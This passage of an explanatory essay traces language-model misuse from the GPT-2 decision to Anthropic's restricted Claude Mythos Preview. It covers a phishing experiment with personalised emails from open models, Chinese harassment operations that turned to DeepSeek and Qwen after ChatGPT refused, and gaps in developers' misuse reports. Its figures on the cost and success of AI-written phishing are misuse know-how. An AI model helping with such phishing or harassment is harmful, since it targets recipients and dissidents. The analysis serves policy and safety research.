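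That is probably too high. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, whereas most of those who received a generic one had none, and people with and without such information may differ in other ways. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, in six groups of about 100. The click rate in these groups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged just under 6%. Measured against that average, personalisation nearly doubled the click rate.

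Even so, the model's emails cost very little, about 3 cents each or 30 cents per click. An experienced security researcher wrote the most successful emails, spending seven minutes on each. At $15 an hour, that comes to $1.75 per email, or about $7 per click. A fraudster paying $2 an hour for equally good human writing would still spend about a dollar per click.

The university let every test email through its spam filter, so the experiment measured how recipients responded but not how many such emails would normally reach them. It also warned employees beforehand that a test was coming, which probably made them more careful than usual. And a click is only the first step in a fraud. Despite these limits, the experiment is the best evidence that a language model makes one of the crimes on OpenAI's list more profitable. It found that better writing raised the share of recipients who responded,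 which had been an open question in the dispute over LLaMA.

Czybik and colleagues wrote the personalised emails with open models on their own computers, including versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, because they imagined an attacker who wanted to hide the work from AI companies. However, they fine-tuned the smaller models on examples generated by GPT-4o, a closed model. The experiment shows that open weights are good enough for targeted phishing, but not whether real criminals choose them over ChatGPT.

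### Harassment, as one user reported it

The most detailed description of harassment comes from status reports that a user asked ChatGPT to polish. The reports covered what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI banned the user's account, which was linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The targets included Chinese dissidents living abroad. According to the reports, operators insulted them in replies, set up fake copies of their accounts and filed false complaints so that platforms would restrict the real ones. They also spread a fake obituary of one dissident, Jie Lijian, with photographs of a gravestone.

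OpenAI found posts that matched several of these claims. An account on X calling itself Jie's funeral committee had published an obituary in August 2023. X had restricted the account of another target, Hui Bo, and a search for his name brought up impostors instead.

In one report, the user wrote that a single unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. That would be a poor result for a campaign meant to persuade the public. But harassment can work even if only the target reads the messages, and the user claimed in the reports that some dissidents had become less active or given up entirely. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, the reassuring argument about distribution applies much less to harassment than to propaganda.

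The operations relied heavily on labour. According to the user, one province had 300 operators. They also used AI for translation, profiling and writing, mostly through open-weight models on their own machines. The reports name two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT and done badly. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and the user said platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

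This is one user's account of colleagues' work, and officials who write status reports have reasons to exaggerate. It is not evidence of how common machine-written harassment is elsewhere, but it shows that a closed model's refusal may achieve little when the person asking can use another model.

### What developers' reports leave out

OpenAI learned about the Chinese operators' use of DeepSeek and Qwen only because one operator asked an OpenAI model for help with paperwork. It normally cannot see what people do with models on their own computers, so developers' reports are a poor guide to the relative importance of open and closed models. If OpenAI bans ten propaganda operations and all ten switch to Llama, its next report will omit them even though they are still running.

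Switching to an open model now means giving up less capability than it used to. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says labels and watermarks are not enough, since someone who runs a model privately can leave them out or remove them. It expects the danger from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because those models take money and skill to run. CopyCop, however, seems to manage with a small model.

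Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, including scams, influence operations and biological misuse, but describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Such reports therefore cannot show whether fraud is rising or how common it is compared with propaganda.

Recorded Future and the researchers who studied spam started instead from the text that reached people, so they could find model-written text whether or not the developer was monitoring the model's use. But they usually can't tell which model wrote it. CopyCop is an exception, mainly because Dougan talked about his methods and his model left traces in the published text.

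People who use closed models may be less careful than those who run their own, or they may want better writing. OpenAI did not know why the two Chinese groups in its June 2026 report used an American model to criticise American AI, even though Chinese strategy favoured local models.

### Clark marks his own forecast

Jack Clark, who had explained the GPT-2 decision to the press as OpenAI's policy director, reviewed the four predictions in 2024. He wrote that "everything we listed here happened", but mostly with much better systems released much later. He also thought the misuse had so far mattered less than OpenAI expected. OpenAI had not listed the most disruptive use of language models, which was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money.

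Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong partly by asking what an evil version of itself would do with GPT-2, because few organisations, even among intelligence agencies, had comparable skills. He also regretted that OpenAI had named misuses, such as impersonation, without running experiments to test them. He thought the study comparing GPT-2's news stories with real ones had been more helpful because it gave the discussion some basis in fact.

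Later evidence mostly supports him. He was writing before the researchers published their spam figure of 51%, which shows that the prediction came true more fully than he could have known. But the figure came six years after the warning and did not alarm Cidon. Personalised phishing is a better reason to doubt that the harms are minor, since models can now cheaply do what used to take an expert several minutes per victim.

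Clark had also become wary of proposals to license AI developers or to make it harder to deploy large open models, because he thought governments seldom give back power once they have it. He was not entirely settled in this view, and accepted that strong regulation might be necessary if models kept improving as he expected. He still fully supported the GPT-2 announcement's suggestion that governments should systematically monitor what AI can do and how it affects society. Two years later, the best figures on misuse still come largely from companies and from researchers who work with them.

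### OpenAI and Brundage disagree about 2019

OpenAI gave its own view of the GPT-2 decision in a March 2025 statement on its approach to safety. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes the passage. OpenAI argued that if AI with human-level abilities were going to arrive in a sudden leap, developers could prepare only by practising "treating the systems of today with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. By 2025, it expected gradual progress and favoured "iterative deployment", in which a developer releases a system, learns from how people use it and improves the safeguards.

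Miles Brundage, who had defended the decision in 2019 and had since left OpenAI, objected to this history. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, so the release was an early example of iterative deployment, not a contrast to it. He said many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution, and argued that none of that caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap.

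Brundage is right about the reasons OpenAI gave at the time. Its February 2019 announcement was about spam, fake news and impersonation, not human-level AI. But OpenAI's talk of practising has some basis, since Toby Shevlane's source "Cameron" had called the decision partly symbolic. Brundage makes the release sound more orderly than it was, as OpenAI didn't announce the stages until May.

Their disagreement mattered more for future models than for GPT-2. Brundage thought the statement set a burden of proof that required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before people could act, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. When EFF criticised OpenAI in 2019, it wanted proof of danger before anyone restricted a model. If Brundage read the statement correctly, OpenAI had moved towards EFF's position.

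Iterative deployment is also much safer when the developer keeps the weights, because lessons from an open-weight release can only improve the next model. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan the approach works best when developers release models often, with small changes between them. He doubted OpenAI's future systems would follow that pattern. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, added that a gradual rollout can expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. GPT-2's staged release reduced this problem by starting with the weakest version.

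### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the general public. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compared this with the GPT-2 decision, which Clark, by then an Anthropic co-founder, had helped to explain in 2019. According to the article, staged release never caught on, and developers instead tested their models, added safeguards and released them. That no longer seemed sufficient for Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at breaking into computers.

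Anthropic had far more evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2. Its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused system OpenBSD, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote a working attack on it without help. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution was justified in this case.

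When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it had shown reporters a story about unicorns and a list of possible misuses. The lesson Clark drew in 2024, that strong claims need strong evidence, applies to that decision.

Anthropic already kept its weights private, as OpenAI had with GPT-3, but it decided that this was not enough for Mythos Preview and also restricted who could use the model. It gave access to eleven named partners, including Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model only to find and repair flaws. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for this work and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

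The delay had a clearer purpose than in 2019. Maintainers can fix a flaw in FreeBSD, whereas EFF had said no company could fix people's susceptibility to fake news. Each flaw fixed makes the model less dangerous to release.

Anthropic said it would test new safeguards on a less capable model before making models like Mythos Preview widely available. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that only one of the cases of misuse it described had involved Mythos-class or Claude Fable models. That case was illicit distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers to copy some of its abilities without obtaining the weights.
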